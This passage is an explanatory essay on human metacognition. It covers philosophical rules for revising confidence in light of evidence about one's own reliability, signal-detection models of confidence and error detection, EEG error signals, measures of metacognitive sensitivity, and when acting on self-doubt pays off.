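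Christensen replies that akratic beliefs can be irrational, but not because they are akratic, and that rationality sometimes requires akrasia. He imagines a student named Dara whose professors all teach that only deductive reasoning is rational. They grant that beliefs based on past experience are generally accurate, but they refuse to call them rational. Dara has good reason to trust his professors about rationality, and good reason to expect that his sandwich will nourish him rather than poison him, as sandwiches always have. So he can sensibly keep his belief about the sandwich while thinking that it isn't rational, because on his professors' theory this is no sign that the belief is false. Amelia's case is different because hypoxia would make her calculations inaccurate, whatever we call them. The example suggests that a thinker needs to respond to evidence that she is likely to be wrong,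 and that the label "irrational" matters only when it is a sign of error.

The opposing view also has a practical problem. The rule "Stay confident if your calculation was sound" doesn't help a pilot who can't tell whether hers was. A pilot with hypoxia would also believe that she was following the rule. Defenders can answer that they are describing what the evidence supports, not offering a guide that people can always follow. That position is coherent, but it doesn't settle how confident Amelia should be when she decides where to fly.

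*Respecting All the Evidence* (Sliwa and Horowitz, 2015) looks for a middle way. Two people might draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, one by reasoning well and the other by reasoning badly, and then both learn that people in their condition reach the right answer only 60 per cent of the time. Sliwa and Horowitz propose that both should be 60 per cent confident in the conclusion that the evidence in fact supports. If each were instead 60 per cent confident in her own conclusion, good and bad reasoning would be treated alike. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the person who reasoned badly doesn't know which conclusion the evidence supports.

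### Recalibrating from 0.9 to 0.7

Sherrilyn Roush, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia entry, has proposed a rule that, unlike anything above, gives the sleepless doctor a number. She starts by comparing our beliefs to the readings of an instrument. If a thermometer reads 20 degrees, and we know that the temperature is usually 18 degrees when it gives that reading, we should conclude that the temperature is 18 degrees.

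Before applying this to people, Roush has to address why doubting one's own judgement can look incoherent. Suppose a doctor is more than 99 per cent confident in a diagnosis, and knows that she is. She also thinks there is more than a 5 per cent chance that she is highly confident and wrong. She must then think there is more than a 5 per cent chance that the diagnosis is wrong, so her confidence in it must be below 95 per cent, which contradicts its being above 99 per cent.

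Roush's solution is to keep two kinds of probability apart. One is the doctor's credence, or degree of belief, which we can write as P. The other, PR, is an objective probability, a fact about how often things turn out as she believes when she believes them to a certain degree. The laws of probability alone don't require the two to match, so as long as the doctor is not completely certain what her credences are, she can doubt her reliability without contradicting herself. She still has to resolve the doubt, and Roush's rule says how:

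P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

If your credence in a claim is x, and claims you believe to degree x are true with probability y, then your credence should become y.

Suppose the doctor's credence that her patient has an embolism is 0.9. She then learns that when she is this tired, the diagnoses to which she gives a credence of 0.9 are right only 70 per cent of the time. So x is 0.9, y is 0.7, and she should lower her credence to 0.7. The reasoning goes as follows:

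1. Her credence in the diagnosis is 0.9.
2. When her credence is 0.9, the objective probability that she is right is 0.7.
3. So the objective probability that this diagnosis is right is 0.7.
4. People should match their credences to what they take the objective probabilities to be. Philosophers call this the Principal Principle, and most find it hard to deny for things like coin tosses.
5. So her credence should be 0.7.

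The change can affect what the doctor does. Given the costs in the Ana and Ben example, a further test is worth ordering when her credence is below 0.9. At 0.9 she could order the test or not, but at 0.7 she should order it.

If she is unsure about her record, she can average the possible accuracy rates. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the judgements she makes with 0.9 confidence when tired are right 70 per cent of the time and that they are right 90 per cent of the time. Her credence in such a judgement should then be 0.8.

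Roush's rule still takes account of what the doctor learned from the patient. If the symptoms had been less clear and her credence had been 0.6, she would have needed to know how often she is right at 0.6, which might be a very different figure. The rule can also raise a credence. Someone who finds that her judgements at 0.7 are right 85 per cent of the time has been underconfident and should raise her credence to 0.85. The rule starts from the doctor's own judgement, so she can follow it even if she misread the evidence.

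She should make the correction only once. After moving to 0.7, she shouldn't look up how often she is right at 0.7 and move again, because the record is of her judgements before any correction.

The rule is only as good as the record it uses, though, and a doctor has many records. She may be right 70 per cent of the time when she is tired, 85 per cent of the time about embolisms, and 90 per cent of the time with patients she has seen before. The formula doesn't determine which figure to use. Evidence about her reliability can also mislead her. If the lack of sleep had not affected her at all, lowering her credence would take her further from the truth. Roush replies that further evidence should correct such errors in the long run, but she concedes that this may take longer than a lifetime.

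### Can a Bayesian stop being certain?

Roush's rule belongs to the Bayesian tradition, in which people update their credences by "conditionalization". When you learn some evidence E, your new credence in a hypothesis H should be the credence that you previously gave to H on the supposition that E is true:

new P(H) = P(H and E) / P(E)

Talbott (2015), in *A Non-Probabilist Principle of Higher-Order Reasoning*, argues that conditionalization is not enough, because it can never make anyone less certain of something she was completely certain about. If P(H) is 1, then P(H and E) equals P(E), so P(H | E), which is P(H and E) divided by P(E), is also 1, whatever E is. A person who is certain that she has never made a mistake in arithmetic will still be certain after conditionalizing on a list of her mistakes.

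The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of the rule for cases where the evidence is itself uncertain. It averages the credence in H if E is true and the credence in H if E is false, weighted by how likely E now seems. But if H was already certain, both credences are 1, so their average is also 1.

Talbott thinks that people often do, and should, reason their way out of certainty. His example is Francis Crick and James Watson, who were working on the structure of DNA when they saw colleagues lose a race to the chemist Linus Pauling. The colleagues had tried to find a protein structure that fitted all the evidence, while Pauling had ignored a piece that didn't fit his model. Talbott imagines that Crick and Watson had done 1,000 calculations and felt certain of every one, then learned that their colleagues had been just as certain of similar calculations and got 1 per cent of them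 wrong. If Crick and Watson have no reason to think themselves more reliable, they should lower their credence in each result from 1 to 0.99 and expect about ten of the 1,000 to be wrong. Roush's rule would also recommend 0.99, but conditionalization can't lower a credence of 1.

Talbott's own principle, which doesn't depend on conditionalization, is about "metacognitive expected relative frequency". A thinker sets aside the content of a judgement and considers what kind of process produced it. She estimates how often judgements are true when that kind of process gives her the same degree of confidence. If the estimate doesn't roughly match her confidence, she has to change something, usually her confidence in Talbott's examples.

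Suppose David works out an 18 per cent tip in his head, gets $4.59, and is 99 per cent confident. If such sums of his have been right 95 per cent of the time, he should lower his confidence to 95 per cent. But if he also checked the answer on a calculator, and sums he checks this way are right 99 per cent of the time, he can stay at 99 per cent, because the record for the narrower category takes priority. This partly answers the question of which record to use, but the thinker needs figures for the narrower category.

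In an appendix, Talbott shows that following the principle minimises expected inaccuracy. He measures inaccuracy as the square of the distance between a person's confidence and the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. If the expected frequency of truth is f and a person's confidence is c, her expected inaccuracy is f(1 − f) + (c − f)², which is lowest when c equals f. If David stays at 0.99 when f is 0.95, his expected inaccuracy is 0.04², or 0.0016, above the minimum. The proof shows that a thinker's confidence should match her estimate of f, but it gives no reason to think the estimate is accurate.

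The simplest Bayesian reply to Talbott is that rational people shouldn't be certain about the world to begin with. David Lewis and Jeffrey both advised against giving any factual claim a credence of 0 or 1. If Crick and Watson had started at 0.9999, news about their colleagues' mistakes could have brought them down to 0.99 by ordinary Bayesian updating. This reply seems adequate for factual claims.

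The strict Bayesian view doesn't work for logic and mathematics, because standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. In an example of Talbott's, Dewey has a hunch about the trillionth digit of pi and is certain that it is 2, while Ian has no idea and gives each of the ten digits a credence of 0.1. The digit is 2, and this follows from the axioms of mathematics, so on the strict Bayesian view anyone who is certain of the axioms should also be certain that the digit is 2. That would make Dewey's hunch rational and Ian's caution irrational, which is surely the wrong way round.

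Daniel Garber suggested relaxing the theory so that people can be unsure whether one statement follows from another. This would help Ian, but Garber still required certainty about the truths of a simpler part of logic, and some of those are too complicated for anyone to check in a lifetime. Isaac Levi allowed people to give up a certainty when they come to see its falsehood as a serious possibility. This would cover Crick and Watson but not Ian, because Levi held that the falsehood of a logical truth is never a serious possibility. Adopting Levi's proposal also means accepting that rational learning involves more than conditionalization.

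Bayesians can also say that their theory describes an ideal reasoner, who would already know the trillionth digit of pi and have no need to doubt her arithmetic. Talbott answers that he wants an account of rationality for human beings, and doubts that they should even aspire to the Bayesian ideal. Christensen's view of Amelia's logic puzzle lies between these two. He accepts the laws of probability as part of the ideal, but thinks that someone with evidence of her own limits does better to break them.

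Talbott is right that conditionalization can't remove a certainty, but it is less clear that removing one requires metacognition. He accepts that people can lose a certainty by ordinary reasoning, as when someone who thought a thing was impossible comes to understand how it could happen. But when a person's only reason for doubt is that people like her often get such questions wrong, it is hard to see how she could respond without estimating her own reliability.

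The principle also applies to itself. Philosophers have proposed many general principles of knowledge and rationality, and most have turned out to have exceptions, so Talbott concludes that he should be less than 50 per cent confident in his own. He regards this as a merit because it shows that the principle applies to its author too.

### Thinkers who have no evidence about themselves

Talbott's principle applies only to people who have already estimated their own reliability, and it doesn't require anyone to do so. Young children can't make such an estimate, and he says their confidence is in order by default. Roush's rule likewise needs a value for y, and Christensen's argument begins when Amelia looks at the altimeter. All three give strong reasons to respond to evidence about one's own reliability, but much weaker reasons to look for it. Sosa comes closest to requiring a search, because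 a hunter who never learns her range can't choose her shots well.

A thinker who tries to estimate how reliable her judgement is can't rely on that judgement alone. Suppose Ben tries to measure his accuracy by reading each scan, deciding what it shows, and then counting how often his reading matches his decision. He will get a perfect score however bad he is. To find out that he reads 80 per cent of scans correctly, and that his doubts don't predict his errors, he needs biopsies, later symptoms, or a colleague who reads the same scans without seeing his answers.

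## How does a mind detect its errors and estimate its confidence?

Ben needs outside evidence to find out how often he misreads scans, but people often notice a single mistake without help. A typist can feel that she has hit the wrong key before she looks at the screen. If she had the information to recognize the mistake, why didn't she use it to hit the right key? Psychologists have tried to answer this with models of how a mind turns unreliable evidence into a choice and then judges that choice.

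### Choosing on noisy evidence

Most of these models build on signal detection theory. Suppose a woman watches a cloud of flickering dots and has to say whether it is drifting left or right. Call the true direction d, with +1 for right and −1 for left. Her eyes and brain don't give her d itself. As Mamassian and de Gardelle (2025), in *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data*, set out the theory, she gets a sample of evidence, X, which is the true signal plus random noise, and she compares it with a cut-off:

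X = d + noise

Answer "right" if X is above the cut-off, and "left" otherwise.

A cloud drifting right produces samples that average +1, but if the noise has a variance of 1, about 16 per cent of them fall below zero. With a cut-off at zero, she will get about 84 per cent of her answers right, and all her mistakes will come from noise.

The theory separates sensitivity from the decision criterion, which a simple count of errors mixes together. Her sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Here it is 2. If the standard deviation doubled, d′ would fall to 1 and she would get only 69 per cent right. The criterion is her cut-off between answering "left" and "right". If she moved it from 0 to +0.5, she would call only 7 per cent of leftward clouds "right" but 31 per cent of rightward clouds "left", and her eyesight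 would be unchanged. Where she should put the criterion depends on what she wants to achieve.

### Three models of confidence

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, define confidence as the probability that a choice, a, matches the true direction, given the evidence available:

confidence = P(a = d | X, a)

They compare three models, which differ in what evidence is available when the woman judges her choice.

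In the first-order model, the sample that drives her choice also determines her confidence. If left and right are equally common and the noise has a variance of 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(d = +1 | X) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2X))

A sample of +0.5 leads her to answer "right" with a confidence of 0.73. A sample of +2 would give 0.98, and a sample of 0 would give 0.5.

This model can explain doubt but not error detection. She answers "right" only when X is above zero, and whenever X is above zero the probability of "right" is above 0.5. The same holds for "left". Her confidence in a two-way choice therefore can't fall below 0.5, because any evidence that would have made her think the choice wrong would have made her choose differently. She can feel that she was guessing, but never that she got it wrong. (With three options she might choose the likeliest at 0.4 and accept that she is probably wrong, but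 she still couldn't think that another option was better.)

Even in this simple model, someone can choose well and be badly overconfident. The formula assumes a particular level of noise in the evidence. If the woman believes that the variance is 0.5 when it is really 1, the 2X in the formula becomes 4X, and a sample of +0.5 gives her a confidence of 0.88 instead of 0.73. Her choices don't change, because they depend only on which side of zero the sample falls. Fleming and Daw show that small mistakes of this kind can produce many of the patterns of overconfidence and underconfidence that experimenters find.

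Their second model, the postdecisional model, lets evidence arrive after the choice:

X_conf = X_act + X_new

X_act is the sample behind her choice, X_new is a later sample, and her confidence depends on their total. Suppose she answers "right" on a sample of +0.5 and then gets a sample of −1.5, for a total of −1. Totals of two samples average +2 or −2 and have a variance of 2, so Bayes' rule gives the same formula as before, with the total in place of X. Her confidence that "right" was correct drops from 0.73 to 0.12, and she now thinks she made a mistake, even though she has received no outside feedback.

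The typist, then, didn't use the better information because it reached her too late. Over 1,000 choices, the woman in the example would get about 159 wrong, and the later sample would lower her confidence below 0.5 in about 107 of these. It would also make her reject about 27 of her 841 correct answers, because later evidence is noisy too.

The third model, which Fleming and Daw call second-order, allows for two samples that are partly independent, perhaps because different parts of the brain process the same sight. X_act drives the choice and X_conf drives the confidence judgement. Each has its own level of noise, and a correlation, ρ, describes how closely they vary together. The confidence judgement has no direct access to X_act, only to X_conf and to the choice itself, so it has to work out from these how good the choice was:

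P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(d | X_conf) × P(a | X_conf, d)

The first term is what the second sample indicates about the direction of the dots. The second is how likely she was to make this choice if the dots were moving that way. Fleming and Daw point out that she would make the same calculation about someone else's answer if she had seen the same dots and heard that person say "right".

Suppose the two samples are independent, each with a variance of 1, and X_conf is −1.5. This sample alone makes "left" about 20 times as likely as "right". But she answers "right" 84 per cent of the time when the dots go right and only 16 per cent when they go left, so her choice alone makes "right" about 5.3 times as likely as "left". Together these give a confidence of 0.21 that her answer is correct. This is higher than the 0.12 of the postdecisional model because the calculation uses only her choice, not the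 weakness of the +0.5 sample behind it. If ρ were 1 and the noise levels were equal, the two samples would be identical and she could not detect an error, as in the first-order model.

One familiar finding doesn't distinguish between the models. When experimenters make the dots easier to read, people become more confident in their correct answers and less confident in their mistakes. The first-order model also predicts this pattern, even though it looks like error detection. If the dots clearly go left, only unusual noise can push a sample above zero, and most of the few samples that get there are barely above it, so confidence in those mistakes is low.

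The second-order model makes a prediction that the simplest model doesn't. If people use their own choices as evidence when judging how confident to be, their confidence should separate correct answers from mistakes better when they rate it after choosing than before. Siedlecka and colleagues found this pattern when they had people judge whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied earlier. Fleming and Daw learned of the experiment only after making the prediction. They had also predicted that average confidence would be lower after a choice. It was, but the difference was not statistically significant.

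### Slips and the brain's response to them

The psychologist Patrick Rabbitt began studying how people notice their own errors in the 1960s. According to Yeung and Summerfield, he and his co-workers found that people making quick, easy choices caught fewer of their own mistakes when the stimulus appeared only briefly. This fits the idea that people's ability to detect their errors depends on continuing to process the stimulus after they respond. Rabbitt compared it to a committee that acts on the first few votes and discovers its mistake as the rest come in.

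But correcting an error seems to be different from knowing about it. Some of the corrections came within 10 to 20 milliseconds of the error, and people made them even when told not to. Reporting an error took much longer, and distracting tasks interfered with it more. People sometimes correct an error without becoming aware of it. Fleming and Daw's models describe when a mind has enough information to conclude that it was wrong, but not whether the person will be aware of that conclusion.

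Scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity show a similar division. Within about 100 milliseconds of a mistake, a negative voltage appears over the front and middle of the head. Researchers trace this error-related negativity (ERN) to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. A positive wave, the error positivity (Pe), follows a few hundred milliseconds later, further back on the head. Yeung and Summerfield describe a task in which people had to look away from a target. They corrected all their wrong eye movements but noticed only half of them. The ERN was equally large whether or not they noticed the error, but the Pe appeared clearly only when they did.

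Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, tested whether people could notice an error without an ERN. Participants pressed one of three keys to identify the middle letter in a row. The letters on either side always called for a different key, and participants knew that responding to them was a mistake. On a third of the trials the middle letter never appeared, so participants who responded to the outer letters could know they were wrong without knowing which key would have been right.

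Of the 33 participants, 21 detected such errors often enough to analyse. When the middle letter was visible, these 21 reported 85 per cent of their errors and wrongly reported an error after 0.5 per cent of their correct answers. When the middle letter was missing, they reported 82 per cent of their responses to the outer letters as errors. These errors produced a Pe but no measurable ERN. Dumsky and colleagues conclude that the ERN depends on some representation of the correct answer, and that people can recognise an error from other evidence, such as knowing the rules of the task.

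The Pe result is clear, but the absence of an ERN depends on which correct answers the errors are compared with. Trials without a middle letter had no correct answers, so the researchers had to use correct answers from other trials. When they used the trials with the longest view of the letter instead of those with a shorter view, a small negative difference appeared. They attribute it to differences between the two sets of correct answers, which is plausible but leaves some doubt. *Single‐Trial Relationships Between the Error‐Related Negativity, Pe, Error‐Related Pupillary Dilation Response* (2026) notes that researchers have also struggled to link the size of the ERN consistently to people's accuracy or speed. So we should not treat the ERN as a direct measure of how well someone knows her own errors.

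People notice fewer errors when the task is harder. In *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness*, Niessen, Wickert and colleagues (2026) showed 21 people four coloured objects, such as a blue ball and a green ice cream, and a picture of two items. If one of the items matched an object in both colour and kind, participants had to choose that object. Otherwise they had to choose the object that differed from both items in colour and kind. They noticed 69 per cent of their errors overall, but only 49 per cent when there was a match and 87 per cent when there wasn't. A second group of 20 people showed almost the same gap.

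These participants detected 49 per cent of their errors and, under the same rule, recognised 99 per cent of their correct answers as correct. When they thought they had made an error, they were usually right. Niessen and colleagues describe the 49 per cent as chance level, but this understates the participants' performance, because someone guessing would have rejected correct answers at the same rate as wrong ones.

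### Changing one's mind

People sometimes reverse a choice while they are still acting on it. Yeung and Summerfield describe an experiment by Resulaj and colleagues in which people moved a handle left or right to show which way dots were drifting. The dots vanished as soon as the handle began to move, but people sometimes started towards one side and then swerved to the other. They did this mostly when the last dots before the movement had favoured the side they swerved to. The brain takes time to process what the eyes see, so this evidence arrived too late to affect the initial choice but in time to correct it.

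If later evidence is generally good, changes of mind should correct more errors than they cause. In *An initial ‘snapshot’ of sensory information* (2022), people got 67 per cent of their first answers right. They changed their minds on 24 per cent of trials, correcting an error on 18.5 per cent of all trials and abandoning a correct answer on 5.4 per cent, which raised their accuracy to 80 per cent. Changes are rarer in other tasks. The four people tested in *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* (2016) revised their choice, their confidence or both on between 2.0 and 8.8 per cent of trials, and three of them clearly corrected more errors than they introduced.

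Delays in processing can't explain every change of mind. *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence* (2020) reports that people told to respond only after the stimulus had gone still reversed 3 per cent of their choices. Most of these reversals came more than 450 milliseconds after the stimulus had gone, which is late for signals from the eye to still be arriving. Perhaps people were reconsidering evidence they already had. In that case, X_new in the postdecisional model needn't be new information from the world, and a person could improve a judgement just by continuing to think about it.

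### Doubts about a biased answer

Someone who presses the wrong key usually knows what the right one was. People who reason badly may be less able to notice their mistake, because the same faulty thinking might produce both the answer and their opinion of it. De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman investigated this in *Biased but in Doubt* (2011), using problems that lead most people to a wrong answer.

In one problem, a psychologist has written descriptions of 995 women and 5 men, and picks one at random. It describes Jo, who is 23, is finishing an engineering degree, and likes to go out cruising with friends, listening to loud music and drinking beer. Most people say Jo is more likely to be a man than a woman. But women outnumber men by 199 to 1, so the description would have to fit men about 199 times as well as women before "man" became the better answer. The researchers chose descriptions that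 were only moderately typical of one group.

When people think aloud about such problems, those who give the tempting answer hardly ever mention the group sizes, which suggests that they ignore them. De Neys and colleagues tested whether people might still detect a conflict that they couldn't put into words. They gave 247 students three problems of this kind and three control problems in which the larger group also matched the description. After each problem, the students rated their confidence from 0 to 100 per cent. They got 95 per cent of the control problems right but only 20 per cent of the others. When they gave the tempting wrong answer, they were about 10 points less confident than on the control problems. The drop also appeared on the first problem each student attempted, so the students hadn't simply learned what the experiment was about.

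A second experiment tested 147 students on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. They read about Bill, who is punctual but unimaginative, and judged whether he was more likely to play in a rock band, or to be an accountant and play in a rock band. The second can't be more likely, because it can only be true if the first is. Only 24 per cent got such problems right, and confidence again dropped by about 10 points among those who got them wrong.

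The third experiment compared 109 adolescents aged about 13 with 126 aged about 16, using both kinds of problem. The older group's confidence fell by 10 points and the younger group's by 4. On the first group-size problem they solved, 16-year-olds who gave the tempting answer were 67 per cent confident on average, compared with 82 per cent for those who got a control problem. The corresponding figures for 13-year-olds were 83 and 82 per cent, so they showed no sign of doubt. These last figures come from groups of fewer than 30.

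De Neys and colleagues conclude that adults detect the conflict between their intuition and the rules of probability but fail to resist the intuition. The results count against the view that people take no notice of the group sizes, but it is less clear that they show people detecting an error. With confidence at 67 per cent, the older adolescents still thought they were probably right. De Neys and colleagues also raise another possibility, which they call the weighing view. People may consider the group sizes, find them less persuasive than the description, and answer accordingly. The first-order model would predict the same drop in confidence, because evidence on both sides leaves less net support for the answer. So the experiments give good evidence that people doubt their answers when intuition conflicts with probability, but people could have this doubt without a separate process that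 checks for mistakes.

### How to score confidence

*Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) distinguishes metacognitive sensitivity, which Ana has and Ben lacks, from bias and efficiency. Bias is whether a person is too sure or not sure enough overall. Efficiency is how good their sensitivity is, given how hard they find the task.

To check calibration, a researcher groups a person's answers by confidence level, such as all those given with 70 per cent confidence, and counts how many in each group were right. The Brier score, which Talbott used to measure inaccuracy, penalises each judgement by the squared distance between confidence and truth, so lower scores are better.

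Suppose a doctor's diagnosis has a 0.7 chance of being right. If she says 0.9, her penalty will be 0.01 if she is right and 0.81 if she is wrong, for an average of

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

If she says 0.7, the average is

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

Talbott's proof implies that no answer has a lower average score than a doctor's honest estimate, so a doctor who wants a good score should state that estimate.

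The Brier score also rewards sensitivity, but mixes it with accuracy. Suppose two clinicians, Ana and Ben, each read 80 scans in 100 correctly and state well-calibrated confidence. Ana says 93 per cent when she feels sure and 50 per cent when she feels doubtful, while Ben always says 80 per cent. A third clinician, Cara, reads 95 scans in 100 correctly and always says 95 per cent.

| | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) | Chance that confidence ranks a correct reading above a mistaken one |
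|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 0.12 | 78% |
| Ben | 80% | 0.16 | 50% |
| Cara | 95% | 0.05 | 50% |

Cara has the best Brier score, although her confidence does not help identify which of her readings are wrong. The last column measures sensitivity directly, as the chance that a randomly chosen correct reading got more confidence than a randomly chosen mistake, with ties counting as half. Researchers call this the area under the type 2 ROC curve. A value of 50 per cent means that confidence is no help in finding the mistakes.

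This measure depends on how hard the task is, though. When the dots are easy to read, most correct answers come from samples far from the criterion, while most mistakes still come from samples near it, so correct answers and mistakes are easier to tell apart. Someone could therefore seem better at judging her own answers just because she had an easier test.

Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a measure called meta-d′ to deal with this. It is based on an imagined observer who uses the same sample for choices and confidence, as in the first-order model. Meta-d′ is the d′ this observer would need for her confidence to separate correct answers from mistakes as well as the real person's does. Because meta-d′ and d′ have the same units, a researcher can divide meta-d′ by d′ to get the M-ratio, a measure of efficiency. An M-ratio of 1 means that a person's confidence is as informative as the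 evidence behind her choices allows.

Most people fall somewhat short of this. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Response Time as a Proxy for Decision Confidence*, analysed 16 datasets from 536 people and found an average d′ of 1.23 and an average meta-d′ of 0.95, a ratio of about 0.77. When they calculated meta-d′ from response times instead of confidence ratings, they got 0.63, and when they used both, they got 1.08. People tended to answer faster when they were right, so their speed contained information about their mistakes that their confidence ratings did not.

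The M-ratio can also exceed 1, which would be impossible if choice and confidence always relied on a single sample. Fleming and Daw's other two models explain this, since good evidence that arrives after a person chooses can make her judgment of the choice more accurate than the choice itself.

### Weaknesses of the scores

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large datasets. He altered the data by lowering confidence ratings by one point on a few correct answers and raising them by one point on a few wrong ones. All 17 scores fell, as they should if they measure how well confidence tracks correctness.

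The measures were less independent of other factors. Meta-d′ and the area under the type 2 curve both rose steeply as the task got easier. The M-ratio almost removed this effect, though it overcorrected a little. But the M-ratio also tended to rise when people used the upper part of the confidence scale, so a person can appear better at judging her own accuracy just because she tends to give high confidence ratings.

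A bigger problem in comparing people is that their scores change from day to day. With 400 trials, scores from the odd-numbered and even-numbered trials agreed almost perfectly. But when 70 people did the same task on six days, the reliability of their M-ratios across days was only 0.42 with 400 trials a day and 0.16 with 50, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The most stable measure was the difference between average confidence when right and when wrong, which reached 0.75, but it depends heavily on difficulty. A single session therefore can't show that Ana is generally better than Ben at judging herself.

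Another distortion comes from mixing easy and hard trials, which Mamassian and de Gardelle warn inflates the M-ratio. A person who can see that one cloud of dots is clear and another is faint will be more confident about the clear one and more often right, and the calculation will count this as insight into her own judgement.

They also object that a single number can't show what went wrong. In their own model, two factors affect confidence ratings. "Confidence noise" makes a person's ratings less accurate than her evidence would allow, and "confidence boost" is the extent to which her ratings draw on information that she didn't use in choosing. A lot of noise can cancel out a large boost. In one of their simulations, an observer with modest noise and a small boost produced the same pattern of high and low ratings as an observer with nearly three times the noise and full access to the correct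 answer. Researchers can separate the two factors only if they use more than two confidence levels or more than two stimulus strengths.

Dayan objects that meta-d′ gives no credit for fine distinctions. Someone who can tell her 80 per cent cases from her 85 per cent cases may score no better than someone who groups them together. He proposes measuring how much a person's confidence reduces our uncertainty about whether she is right. Before Ana says how sure she is, there are 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether a given reading is correct. Her confidence removes 0.16 of them on average, while Ben's feelings of doubt remove none. Fitousi (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, used several such measures in a face-matching task and found that they largely agreed.

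These measures make fewer assumptions about how confidence arises, but they would give a clinician who felt sure mainly when she was wrong the same score as one who felt sure mainly when she was right. A researcher with their records could learn just as much from either clinician's confidence, even though the first clinician would be badly misled by her own. This can also happen in practice. Fitousi cites work by the psychologist Asher Koriat, who found that people are most confident in the answer that most others would give, so on questions that most people get wrong, they can be more confident when they are wrong than when they are right.

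All this work also relies heavily on one kind of task, in which people make hundreds of quick choices between two options and the experimenter knows the right answer. *Metacognitive efficiency in learned value-based choice* (2026) notes that researchers still lack an established way to estimate metacognitive ability in tasks where people learn from rewards which option to choose. In these tasks, a good choice can turn out badly by chance, so it is harder to tell which choices the person should have doubted.

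## What is self-monitoring worth, and what checks the monitor?

Confidence scores measure how well people know when they are right, but not whether this knowledge helps them. One way to test this is to let people decline to answer.

### When to answer and when to hold back

Suppose an examiner gives g points for a right answer, takes away l points for a wrong one, and gives nothing for a blank. A candidate whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect to score

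p × g − (1 − p) × l

if she writes it down. A blank scores 0, so she should answer only when this is above 0. That means p × g must be greater than (1 − p) × l, which rearranges to

p > l / (l + g)

With g = 1 and l = 4, she should answer only if she is more than 80 per cent confident. Suppose half the questions are easy for her, with a 0.95 chance of success, and half are hard, with a 0.6 chance. Answering an easy question earns her 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 points on average, and answering a hard one earns her 0.6 − 0.4 × 4 = −1.

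| What she does | Average score per question |
|---|---|
| Answers everything | (0.75 − 1) / 2 = −0.125 |
| Answers nothing | 0 |
| Answers only the easy questions | 0.75 / 2 = +0.375 |

If she couldn't tell the easy questions from the hard ones, she would do best to leave them all blank, even though she would get 77.5 per cent right if she answered them all. Being able to tell them apart is therefore worth 0.375 points a question.

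The same rule gives the two clinicians, Ana and Ben, their 90 per cent threshold, with g = 1 (what they save by skipping the test) and l = 9 (the extra loss from a wrong diagnosis).

How much the candidate gains from self-monitoring depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty were 1 point, the threshold would be 0.5 and she should answer every question. If it were 20 points, the threshold would be just over 0.95 and she should answer none. Sorting the questions helps her only if the penalty is between 1.5 and 19 points.

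The value of self-monitoring also depends on how well she sorts the questions. If she mistook a fifth of the easy questions for hard ones and a fifth of the hard ones for easy ones, her average would fall from 0.375 to 0.2. If she misjudged more than about 43 per cent of each kind, she would do better to leave the paper blank. Even perfect sorting won't help if she overestimates her chances on the hard questions enough to answer them. If she thinks she has a 0.85 chance on each of them, she will answer every question and average −0.125.

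The rule takes g and l as given. An examiner can announce them, but when a mistake would harm someone else, how large l should be is partly a moral question.

### Do people act on their doubts?

It is hard to test whether people use their confidence in this way, because confidence usually rises and falls with accuracy. People who look for more information on hard problems might be responding to the difficulty rather than to how sure they feel. The psychologists Kobe Desender, Annika Boldt and Nick Yeung separated confidence from accuracy in a 2018 study in which people judged the average colour of a group of shapes. Some groups were hard to judge because the average was close to the dividing line, and others because the colours varied a lot. People were about equally accurate with both kinds, but they felt less confident and asked for more information more often when the colours varied a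 lot.

This is good evidence that confidence itself guides the search for information. It also shows a weakness of relying on confidence, since people sought extra help with the varied colours even though they were no more likely to get them wrong.

People also use their confidence to decide how hard to work, though not always well. The overconfident learners Nelson and Narens described were acting on their confidence when they stopped studying too soon. A well-known puzzle shows a different failure. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

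*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) cites a series of experiments that suggest people who say 10 cents do consider that they might be wrong, though psychologists first thought they never did. People take longer over problems like this than over versions with no tempting wrong answer, and they feel less sure that they are right. Many still give the wrong answer. Like the students who underrated group sizes in the experiments by De Neys and colleagues, they have some doubt but do not act on it enough.

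Thorstad argues that their self-monitoring may nevertheless be rational. Someone with a quick answer in mind can err by letting a bad answer stand or by wasting effort working out an answer that was already right. To catch every bad answer, she would have to work everything out, which would take far too much effort. So even a well-adjusted monitor will miss some errors. Thorstad adds that when researchers change the numbers in the puzzle, people tend not to make the mistake, which suggests that their monitoring rarely fails on problems of this kind.

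A single missed error doesn't show that someone monitors herself badly. But the argument that people balance effort and accuracy well depends on how much effort checking takes, and in the bat-and-ball problem, it takes only a few seconds to add 10 cents to $1.10. To support it, researchers would also have to measure how often the extra effort would have been worthwhile.

### When a fixed response does better

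Sometimes an agent should ignore information even when it is free. In *Adaptive plasticity*, Godfrey-Smith (1996) asks when an organism should adjust its behaviour to an imperfect cue and when it should behave the same way regardless of the cue.

Suppose a bird hunts two kinds of prey, A and B, which it has to catch in different ways. Prey A is there on 90 per cent of days and prey B on the other 10 per cent. The bird has a cue, such as a sound, that indicates the right prey 80 per cent of the time. The bird will hunt in the right way on 80 per cent of days if it follows the cue, and on 90 per cent if it ignores the cue and always hunts for A. If both mistakes are equally bad, the bird should ignore the cue.

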